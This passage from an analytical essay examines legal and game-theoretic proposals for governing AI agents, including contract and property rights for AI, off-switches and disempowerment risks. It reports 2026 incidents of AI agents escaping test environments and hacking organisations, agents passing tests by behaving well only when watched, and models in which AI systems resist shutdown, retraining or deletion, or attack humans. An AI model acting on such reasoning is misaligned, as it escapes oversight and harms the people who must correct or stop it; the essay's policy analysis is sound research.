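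Records can also create problems. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that customers may concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories, even when newcomers are just as good. They also raise the possibility of letting agents trade their records. Trading could reward an agent for building a good reputation, but a cheat might buy a good record and use it to commit a single large fraud. For agents that work for human owners, attaching the record to the owner would make this harder.

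### Training agents to obey the law

Penalties work badly on an agent that has nothing to lose, so some scholars want developers to build obedience to the law into the agent. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be built to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. They propose that the law impose duties directly on the agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

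Earlier proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. A model could therefore apply the general rule against fraud to a new kind of flour contract, though it would sometimes face the same uncertainty as a human lawyer.

Instructing models to behave well had mixed results in the earlier experiments, and the models that kept their contracts earned less. Training might have a more lasting effect than instructions, but a business can still choose a less scrupulous model.

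Training therefore needs support from outside the agent. Hadfield and Koh suggest something like occupational licensing, which could require agents to have special training before working in law, finance or critical infrastructure. A regulator could refuse a licence to an agent that broke the law in tests. That would reduce the competitive advantage of lawless agents, unless they behaved well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only when tested. Developers and owners would still need to be liable in cases that the tests missed.

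### Regulators pursue the companies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The agents had no money that a court could take, and no regulator has tried to punish them.

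The European Commission turned to the developers instead, sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

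According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about safety.

Both developers are easy to identify, have much to lose and operate where these authorities can reach them. It is less certain that the European rules apply, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers dispute the Act's scope, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

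Detection is another weak point. Both companies disclosed their own incidents, and a company that expects a large fine may be slower to disclose the next one. Regulators could discourage this by punishing concealment more heavily than the original failure, if they have an independent way to discover what a company has hidden.

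## The game-theoretic case for giving AI systems contract and property rights

The European Commission can fine OpenAI because the company has money and a legal name, but fining a developer achieves much less once its AI system can act on its own. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would then be safer if the system itself could make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it. Humans would still run the courts. The argument depends on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious or deserve kind treatment.

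### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein start with an AI system that has different goals from the humans around it and can anticipate what others will do. It is powerful enough that humans cannot be sure of controlling it, but not powerful enough to defeat them without risk. Its goals could differ even without faulty training. For example, two rival groups could each build a system that served them faithfully, and the two systems would still be in conflict.

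Under current law the system is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to replace it. A system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The developer may delete or retrain the old system at will, and the police and courts would side with the developer if the system resisted. The system also has no spare time or money to pursue its own goals. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that a system that humans can modify or shut down at any moment has reason to escape, or to persuade people to give it more autonomy.

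Replacing the system can also create an externality. The developer gains a better product, but if the old system fights back, it may hurt people who never dealt with the developer.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is any attempt to stop the other side from pursuing its goals for good, so shutting a system down or retraining it counts as a human attack. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' first:

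| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had at peace.

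The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order assumes that a lone attacker does better than it would in peace. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the winner was left with 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace would be an equilibrium without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

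### Why threats, promises and a right to exist fall short

Threatening the AI system with punishment would add little, because it already expects humans to delete it. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work either, because no court would be left to enforce it if the system overpowered humanity, and the system would no longer exist to sue if humans destroyed it.

People who worry that AI systems might suffer often propose a more basic right, such as a right not to be deleted without good reason. The owner could still make the system work entirely for the owner's benefit. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when humans exploit obedient AIs, this right lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500 and raises the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500. The AIs obey because fighting would bring them only 1,000, and the humans keep exploiting them because leaving them alone would bring the humans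 only 3,000.

This avoids a war only if the right transfers more than 1,000 and less than 2,000. With a smaller transfer the AIs will fight, and with a larger one the humans will prefer to leave the AIs alone, in which case the AIs could gain by attacking. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could prevent both outcomes, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that no version of the right would produce a safe equilibrium.

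However, they go too far in suggesting that the right might then have no effect. Suppose a lone attack is worth 3,999 and the right transfers 1,100. Neither side then has a choice that is always best, so in equilibrium each chooses at random with fixed odds. With these payoffs the AIs attack about 9% of the time, which is still dangerous but much better than without the right, when they always attack.

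Their stronger objection is that humans can't credibly promise to uphold this right. Whatever it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share, so humans always have a reason to take it back. An AI system that expects them to do so may as well attack now. The problem is worse if either side expects the balance of power to shift, since the side that is ahead may prefer to fight before it loses its lead.

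### Many small trades

Trade can make both sides better off. An AI system needs computing power, which humans own, and humans might want a new vaccine. If they agree to exchange a month of computing time for a vaccine design, a court can enforce the contract, because the court will still exist whoever wins the case.

An AI system would need property rights as well as contract rights, so that nobody could confiscate what it earned. It would also need a right to sue people who damaged it, because otherwise a customer could threaten to delete it unless it accepted a lower price.

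Each trade in the model works like the earlier sale with a court, so both sides keep their word and each earns 3. That is far less than the 5,000 that a lone attacker can win, but an attack ends the game, while the parties can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that both do best by keeping the peace.

They support this with evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Random assignment rules out the explanation that peaceful people chose to trade, but a change in votes doesn't show that trade can prevent a war. In both cases, neither side could replace the other's workers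 with copies of itself, as AI systems might be able to do.

### How patient the two sides must be

The count of 1,667 trades applies when a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That holds only if both sides are extremely patient. With a discount factor of d from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), as in the earlier buyer-and-seller game, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6,000, and the total passes 5,000 after 3,583 trades. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades is enough.

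How patient the two sides must be depends on how often they trade. If they trade once a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today, which is not especially patient. If they trade once a year, it means valuing the two gains almost exactly the same.

The yearly gain from trade is a more useful measure. Suppose an AI system values next year's trade at 90% of this year's. Peace then beats a lone attack if trade brings the system more than 500 a year, which takes 167 trades worth 3 each. If it values next year's trade at only 50% of this year's, perhaps because it sees a 50% chance that it will still be trading by then, it needs more than 2,500 a year, or 834 trades. Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AI systems to make billions of contracts, so there may well be enough trade, but their model assumes this volume and cannot show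 that it will occur.

In the model, an attacker also loses everything it has earned from trade. The article's appendix has a three-round version in which each trade is worth 4 and a lone attack 10. An AI system that trades twice and then attacks ends up with 10, losing the 8 it had already earned. It is hard to see why, since a system that has used its computing time still has the results, and humans who have bought a vaccine still have the vaccine.

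If the attacker kept its earlier gains, it would finish with 18, versus 12 from trading in all three rounds. Both sides would therefore attack in the third round. Since each would expect this, neither would have a reason to wait, and both would attack in the first round.

The three-round example therefore gives little support to the case for rights. Whether a side should attack on any given day depends on whether future trade is worth more than an attack, regardless of how much the two sides have already earned. In the open-ended relationship that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, future trade can be worth more every day if both sides are patient enough. But trade also makes both sides richer, which gives an attacker more to seize. If the amount an attacker could seize grew as fast as the value of future trade, more trade would not make peace more secure.

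### Peace also requires trust

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. An AI system that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

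The payoffs show how much trust is needed. Let V be the value of future trade, and p the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is worth pV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore better only if:

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

Trade would be a very poor basis for peace if it were worth only slightly more than an attack. When trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will not attack. The required confidence falls to 50% when trade is worth 6,000 and to 10% when it is worth 14,000.

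Salib and Goldstein think law could supply some of this trust by creating a focal point, an outcome that parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. If a public statute lets AI systems enforce contracts, each side has some reason to expect the other to trade. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before any AI system is dangerous. Humans could then still take everything an AI system produced, so paying for it would be a costly and therefore more believable sign of their intentions.

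Hendrycks would instead withhold all rights for decades. An early gesture is also limited evidence of goodwill, since a later and much stronger system might reason that humans were generous to its predecessors only because they gave up little by it.

### One player or many

The model treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker, and that the first highly capable system might discourage investment in rivals. The second point looks doubtful, because several companies already sell competing systems and more than one could reach that level of capability at about the same time.

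Having many independent systems makes peace harder to keep in one respect, because any one of them could attack. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1% chance of attacking, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. But systems that profit from trade with humans would have a reason to help stop the attacker, as in Hendrycks's AI Leviathan. A model with one AI player cannot be used to determine which effect would be larger.

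Humans also act as many players rather than one. A developer that replaces an old AI system keeps the profit but shares the danger with everyone else, so it may go ahead even when humanity as a whole would do better to trade with it. This strengthens the case for a law restraining developers. But one country's law would not bind a developer or an army in another, and an AI system would have to consider the risk of attack from developers and armies everywhere.

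### Too weak or too strong

Rights can change the outcome only for AI systems of moderate power. Humans can control weaker systems without offering them anything. A system strong enough to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing has no need to keep the peace, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect humans from it.

They argue that the middle range is wide, because even a likely winner loses something in a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of taking the rest. Each side would get 40% on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

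Peace on such terms could still be bleak for humans. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% of the world's resources from a war and humans would expect 8%. Both sides would still gain from settling, but the settlement could leave humans with only 9%.

Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI system become unstoppable, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein concede this but expect rights to reduce the danger on balance, because conflict is practically certain in their model if AI systems have no rights.

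The case for rights depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that without rights, war is certain and humans lose half the time, and that with rights, war happens only if the AI system becomes unstoppable, in which case humans always lose. Rights then make humans safer as long as the chance of the system becoming unstoppable is below 50%. But if humans were good enough at retraining and shutting down AI systems that war broke out only 20% of the time without rights, they would lose 10% of the time. Rights would then help only if the chance of the system becoming unstoppable was below 10%.

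### What humans could still sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something to offer. They could sell land and computers, but each only once. After that they would have mostly their labor to sell, and Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to be more efficient than humans at every economically valuable task.

Humans might still find work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others do it better.

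Suppose an AI system has only 100 hours of chip time a day. In one hour it can do $1,000 worth of drug design, or it can direct robots that repair ten servers. A human mechanic repairs four servers in a day and can't design drugs. If the AI system repaired those four servers itself, it would use 0.4 hours of chip time and lose $400 of drug design. So it gains by hiring the mechanic for anything less than $400. If the mechanic could earn $100 elsewhere, a wage of $250 leaves each of them $150 better off.

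The system's superiority in drug design makes the mechanic worth hiring. If an hour of drug design were worth $10,000, the AI system would pay up to $4,000 for the same four repairs. Salib and Goldstein infer that trade could become more valuable as AI systems improve. But if the system also became ten times better at repairs, the four repairs would again be worth only $400 to it. If it became ten times better only at repairs, they would be worth $40.

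Salib and Goldstein suggest that a law might forbid AI systems from improving at tasks that humans still do better. That would protect human jobs, but people would lose the benefits of better AI systems in those fields.

Comparative advantage also leaves out the resources needed to keep the mechanic alive. Suppose that feeding, housing and transporting the mechanic takes 100 kilowatt-hours a day, and that an hour of chip time uses one kilowatt-hour. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, the mechanic is still worth hiring. But if the AI system has idle chips and too little electricity to run them, the energy that supports the mechanic for a day could instead run those chips for 100 hours. That is long enough to direct the repair of 1,000 servers, whereas the mechanic would repair four.

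If courts still protect property, the AI system has to buy that energy. It would pay up to $100,000 for 100 kilowatt-hours, because it could use them to do $100,000 worth of drug design. A mechanic earning at most $400 a day could not match that price, but one who owned a power station would be rich. Humans in such an economy would therefore depend much more on their property than on their wages. But an AI system would also gain most from seizing their property in these conditions.

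Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope a very capable system would end the shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, and then be short of chips again. But a system short of chips would have a strong incentive to build more chip factories, and it might keep building until it ran short of energy, land or something else that people need.

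Even when comparative advantage holds, it guarantees only that trade brings some gain. For peace, the AI system must gain more from trading than from attacking. Suppose hiring the mechanic is worth $150 a day to the system, but using the mechanic's house and garden as a site for more chips would be worth $1,000 a day. The system will then keep the peace only if an attack is risky enough or would use up enough resources.

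### The rights monster

The main objection to the proposal is that humans would lose control of AI systems through the rights meant to protect them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any right granted to AI would start a slide towards what they call a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology.

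Part of their paper is about whether AI systems deserve the same rights as humans. They argue that current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would not be the unified, lasting kind on which human personhood rests. Salib and Goldstein could accept all of this, because they propose rights for AI systems for the sake of human safety. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems should have the rights that companies already have.

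Hoel (2026) gives the simplest form of the argument about control in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*: rights exist to free their holders from control and give them power to act. He adds that AI systems can copy themselves, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. Salib and Goldstein do not propose votes for AI. They want roughly what the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* calls "thin" personhood, which excludes voting and free speech.

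Hoel worries more that thin rights would expand. Unlike companies, AI systems could argue for more rights themselves, and many people would sympathise with them. Companies have also gained many of the rights of persons over the centuries, including the right in the United States to spend money to influence elections. An AI system that ran a company could use all of these rights. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is considering a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. They want the law to require human control of AI systems instead, with a register of the systems and decisions that people can read in court.

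Private law rights don't always lead to political ones. Salib and Goldstein give the example of foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote in federal elections. American courts enforce their contracts, and both groups have long kept their private rights without gaining full political rights. Private rights did lead to political ones for American companies, however, and AI systems that earned a large share of national income would have far more money to spend on changing the rules than most immigrants do.

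### Duties that come with the rights

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems several rights that humans have. An AI system would have no right to copy itself without oversight, to improve its own abilities or to keep its activities private. It might have to disclose how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The law could also forbid it from buying weapons or political influence.

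They argue that AI systems need rights before such duties can deter them, because a system that owns nothing has nothing to forfeit. A system with property and customers could be fined for a small breach and lose its right to do business for a larger one. They would base the fine on how far the breach helped the system escape control, because the harm done so far may be zero when a system secretly buys chips to make itself more powerful.

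Fines would work for breaches that leave the courts in charge. But if a system expects that secretly buying chips will put it beyond the reach of every court, it will expect to pay a fine only if it fails. A court couldn't deter that attempt with a fine of any size, just as it couldn't enforce a promise not to attack. Regulators would have to find the chips before the system used them.

For this reason Salib and Goldstein also want humans to keep some means of defence. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make it risky for an AI system to attack. Humans could also prepare a device to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. Both measures would give humans enforcement power that does not depend on AI systems respecting the law, but an AI system might see them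 as preparations for a human attack and try to disable them first.

Salib and Goldstein play down the danger of granting rights too early because they expect that people would unite and override those rights after a frightening incident. Yet their proposal works only if AI systems believe that their rights will last. One solution would be to take rights only from systems that break the law, as courts do with human criminals. But Salib and Goldstein imagine people deciding that it was no longer safe to share the world with AI systems at all. A peaceful system could then lose everything because of what another system did, and if it foresaw this, it would have less reason to stay peaceful.

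### Switching off a system that has rights

Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have warned that rights could make it harder to shut down a dangerous AI system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could give an AI system rights and still require it to have an off-switch. They take no position on whether anyone should build AI systems that would qualify for such rights, and they present their proposal as a fallback if a ban on building them is the first choice.

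Alexander and Simon consider much stronger rights than Salib and Goldstein do, including something like a human being's right to go on existing. They apply to AI the same principles that courts use to weigh one person's rights against another's safety. They distinguish between deleting a system permanently and suspending it while keeping its weights and current state, so that someone can restart it later. They conclude that deletion would be hard to justify if the system had a right to exist, but that the law would permit suspension in almost every situation where safety required it. The law could make a system's continued operation depend on regular safety reviews, perhaps by another AI system that humans trust.

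Legal procedure need not cause a dangerous delay. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten food before giving its owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A court could likewise allow an AI system to be suspended in an emergency before a hearing, and less would be at stake because suspension is reversible.

Alexander and Simon also argue that rights could make AI systems easier to shut down, because a system that faces deletion has strong reason to resist, while one that expects a fair review might cooperate. They compare the second case to detaining a cooperative suspect, which takes more paperwork but is much safer than forcing a shutdown on a system that resists.

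Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of escaping if it resists, and humans will delete it if it fails. If they plan to delete it anyway, it loses nothing by resisting. If they plan only to suspend it, and it doesn't mind the delay, it does better by cooperating if it thinks they are more than 30% likely to restart it.

The systems that humans most need to switch off would have the least reason to cooperate. A system that has made a harmless mistake can expect a review to clear it, but one that has secretly been preparing an attack can expect to be found out by a careful review and never restarted. For that system, suspension is little better than deletion, so humans would need to be able to switch it off against its will. A court order would give them the legal authority to do so, but not the practical ability.

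## Whether property rights survive when AI systems hold enforcement power

Suppose AI systems ran the police, the courts and the power stations, and humans lived on rent and dividends from property they had bought earlier. No human could make the AI systems respect those property rights. Some writers think the AI systems would respect them anyway, because they would need secure property rights to deal with one another.

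### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry more about sharing a good law with future robots than about giving them the right values. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need neighbours who will leave their savings alone, even if those neighbours don't share their tastes. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could buy a comfortable place on the edge of a very rich society.

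Hanson's follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, argues that the robots would not simply rob retired humans. Workers could rob retirees today, but organising to do it takes so much effort that only a large group would be worth robbing. Success would also make the next robbery easier to organise, so everyone would have more reason to fear being the next victim. A group with many friends and business partners is especially hard to attack, because it hears about the plan early and others lose when it suffers. The argument depends on the robots living and trading among humans and gaining power gradually and peacefully.

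Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, extended this reasoning by describing law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever comes under attack. Anyone who wants to break that promise has to recruit most of the group's power in secret, and each person they approach has good reason to report them. This obstacle doesn't depend on kindness, so it could also restrain robots. It is weaker when fewer parties hold power, because three AI systems that held half the world's power could conspire much more easily than millions could.

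Grace also saw a danger in a clear division between humans and robots. Conspirators would hardly need to recruit, because each could guess which side the others would take. Each could also expect only the other group to be robbed, and so would have less reason to fear being next. She therefore hoped for a great variety of robots and human-robot combinations, and warned against giving humans and robots separate laws. She was unsure how much of today's peace comes from compassion, which robots might lack.

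### The fear of being next

In early 2026, Guive Assadi turned these ideas into a proposal in *The case for AI property rights*. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He would let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own land, shares and bonds, although he doesn't think the models of that time qualified. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AI systems wanting human labour, but Assadi's is meant to work even if humans produce nothing. If AI systems seized everything humans owned, he argues, each would have to wonder whether it was next. He adds that even a system sure of its own safety would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

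In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the objection that AI systems could agree to rob only owners who do no useful work. Assadi answered that AI systems will become useless too, because newer models will replace the best current ones. An outdated model living on its savings would then be in the same position as a human.

Filan also asked about AI systems so good that nothing could replace them. In this scenario, they do 60% of the world's work and weaker systems do the other 40%. Assadi thinks that if the strong systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might demand higher wages, or destroy their own computers if they expected to lose them. Filan pointed out that the strong systems would face a temptation human conquerors never had, because they could take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them.

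A simple calculation shows how much risk would deter AI systems from seizing human property. Suppose humans own 10% of all wealth, and the AI systems can seize it at no cost and share it in proportion to what each already owns. Every AI system becomes 11% richer. If the seizure also creates a chance of more than 10% that each will later lose everything, they are worse off on average. In general, the new risk has to exceed the humans' share of total wealth to deter seizure. If humans owned only 1%, a risk of just over 1% would be enough to protect them.

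As humans became relatively poorer, AI systems would have less to gain from taking their property. But if every AI system is confident that only humans will be robbed, the theft adds almost no risk to the systems' own property, and even a tiny human share is worth taking.

### Three ways the protection could fail

A single dominant AI could have secure property while nobody else did. Assadi concedes that such a system would have no reason to spare humans, because it would have no partners to frighten. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5–10%. Whether one happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each improvement lets AI do enough extra research to bring the next one sooner, and slows down if r is below 1.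 Assadi thinks r is about equally likely to have been above or below 1 in recent years, but expects it to be lower when developers can't add chips or outside data quickly enough.

A group of AI systems might instead coordinate so well that they need property law much less than humans do. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties struggle to coordinate when they have private information or can't commit to keeping a promise. Reading each other's code may not help much, because neural networks are hard to interpret. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in it.

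He adds that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But the police who protect the ice cream seller don't work for Amazon, so the comparison fits AI systems that hold property under human courts much better than the harder case of AI systems that run enforcement.

The remaining possibility is a rule that protects AI systems simply because they are AI systems. Assadi sees no strong reason for the line to fall between humans and AI systems, since mixed coalitions of the two could form instead. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would itself draw that line, and cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. His warning is fair, but equal rights would not remove the line, because AI systems could still easily tell humans apart from every kind of AI. They could use that distinction to decide whom to protect without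 hating humans, as long as they all trusted it as the boundary.

### Alaska and Russia

Assadi tests his argument on several historical and imaginary seizures. In one, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution, and they would win a war. His main answer is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Each American outside Alaska would also gain only about $3,000. But Alaskans have jobs, relatives in other states and the same legal status as everyone else, and any of these might protect them. Humans who lived off their property among much more capable AI systems might have none of these protections.

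Some people in Alaska's history lacked that status. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the federal government to compensate a group of Tlingit people for timber it had sold from their land, because Congress had never recognised their title. The ruling applied only to unrecognised Native land, so other Americans had little reason to fear for their timber. In 1971, Congress settled Alaska Native claims by granting land and nearly $1 billion.

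Assadi's evidence that seizures cause economic collapse comes mainly from War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, who reconstructed Russia's national income in 2011, also found that the economy did much worse in these years than during the First World War. However, Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from the totals how much of the damage came from the seizures.

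The Bolsheviks also took from people who were producing. A peasant who expects officials to take the surplus will sow less next year, but humans who lived entirely on rent would have no work to cut back. Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell their farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and resold it to tenants. The economy then grew rapidly for two decades. Investors evidently did not conclude that their factories would be next, perhaps because the reform had clear limits and an outside power backed them. Seizing property from idle owners therefore need not ruin everyone else, which is a serious problem for Assadi's argument.

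### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokees from the American Southeast a harmful mistake. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged Native Americans to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without hardship. Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy, and Assadi argues that other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

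That may be right about the cost to the country, but it did not save the Cherokees, who had met much of Hanson's condition about integration. By 1830 many of them ran farms and traded with white neighbours, and they had a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and the federal government did not enforce it. The state gave Cherokee land to white Georgians by lottery. In 1838 soldiers began driving out most of the Cherokees who remained, and thousands died.

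The historian Claudio Saunt describes in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) how bankers in New York and Boston financed speculation in land taken from Native nations in the Southeast. The bankers depended on secure property themselves, but they invested in the seizure instead of fearing it because they could be confident that it would not extend to white owners. This is Assadi's third kind of failure, and it happened in a country with courts, newspapers and a strong attachment to private property.

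Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited those who did it. British colonists fought the Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s and early 1830s and then moved most of the survivors to a small island. Assadi says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But the historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the survivors agreed to leave after negotiating with the governor's envoy, and that the government then broke the agreement. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania, although Assadi writes that they died out.

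If Reynolds is right, this is a worse precedent for humans. Assadi is reassured that AI systems can talk to us, but the colonists could talk to the Tasmanians too. The Tasmanians had bargaining power while they could still raid farms, and lost it when they stopped fighting, because no court would hold the colonists to their promises.

From these cases, Assadi concludes that AI systems are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate AI society appears suddenly. He hopes that AI systems will instead join human organisations gradually. The Tasmanian case supports his fear of sudden contact, but the Cherokee case suggests that gradual integration can still fail if the stronger group controls enforcement and shares a simple rule about whose property counts.

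### Whether AI progress is gradual enough

Assadi expects gradual integration because AI abilities are uneven. When he wrote, models could solve mathematics olympiad problems but struggled to shop online or book a flight. His examples were soon out of date. By autumn 2026, Amazon was fighting to keep shopping agents off its site, and AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

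AI systems' abilities remain uneven, as Epoch AI's tests of everyday work showed. Several companies have systems of similar strength, which makes a single dominant AI less likely for now. But AI now does much of the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) quotes the creator of the programming agent Claude Code, who reported in December 2025 that the agent had written all his contributions to it over the previous thirty days. A year later, AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. This evidence doesn't prove that r is above 1, and chips are still scarce, but it makes a 5–10% chance of an intelligence explosion look low.

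The argument also holds only if AI systems spend a long time owning, lending and trading under human law while they still depend on humans. That period has barely begun, because no AI system legally owns anything. If AI capabilities keep growing at their current pace and the law doesn't change, AI systems could gain enforcement power before they have any property to lose.

### Peace on worsening terms

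AI systems could respect every agreement and still leave humans with very little. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources, neither side will accept less in a settlement than it expects from fighting. The table shows how the terms change with each side's odds of winning.

| AI systems' chance of winning | Least humans would accept | Least AI systems would accept | Humans' share in a peaceful settlement |
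|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 70% | 24% | 56% | 24–44% |
| 90% | 8% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 79.2% | 0.8–20.8% |

A peaceful settlement exists in every row of the table, but humans' share shrinks as AI systems become stronger. If AI systems could renegotiate whenever their strength grew, humans' share might fall from one row to the next without any fighting. Eight per cent of a much larger economy could still make people rich, provided it included enough food, land and energy.

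An expected change in strength can also start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained this as a commitment problem. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year for the next 20 years, and a war would cut annual output to 80. Humans have an even chance of winning today, so by fighting now they can expect 40 units a year, or 800 in total.

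Now suppose everyone knows that next year the AI systems' chance of winning will jump to 90%. From then on, the AI systems will insist on at least 72 units a year, which leaves humans with at most 28. Even if the AI systems handed over all 100 units this year, humans would get only 100 + 19 × 28 = 632, which is less than they can expect from attacking now. Both sides would prefer an equal split for 20 years, which would give each of them 1,000, but the AI systems can't credibly promise to maintain it once they are stronger.

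A slower change is much less dangerous. If the AI systems' chance of winning rises only to 52% next year, the value of fighting to humans falls from 40 a year to 38.4. By waiting a year, humans lose about 30 units over the remaining 19 years, and the AI systems can make up for that by giving them a larger share this year. Hanson and Assadi want AI power to grow gradually so that AI systems become attached to human law. Gradual growth also gives humans less reason to strike first.

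Each side also needs to know how strong the other is. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to privacy partly because parties that misjudge each other's strength find it harder to agree on terms. Assadi argues that the same two problems, private information and broken promises, will keep AI systems from combining perfectly against humans. But those problems would also make it harder for humans and AI systems to settle disputes peacefully.

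### Losing property without theft

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if no AI system broke the law or tried to take power. It argues that states and markets serve people fairly well partly because governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems took over these roles, voting and property law might continue, but officials would have less reason to care what humans wanted.

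Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and often listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Norway is an encouraging exception because it stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army.

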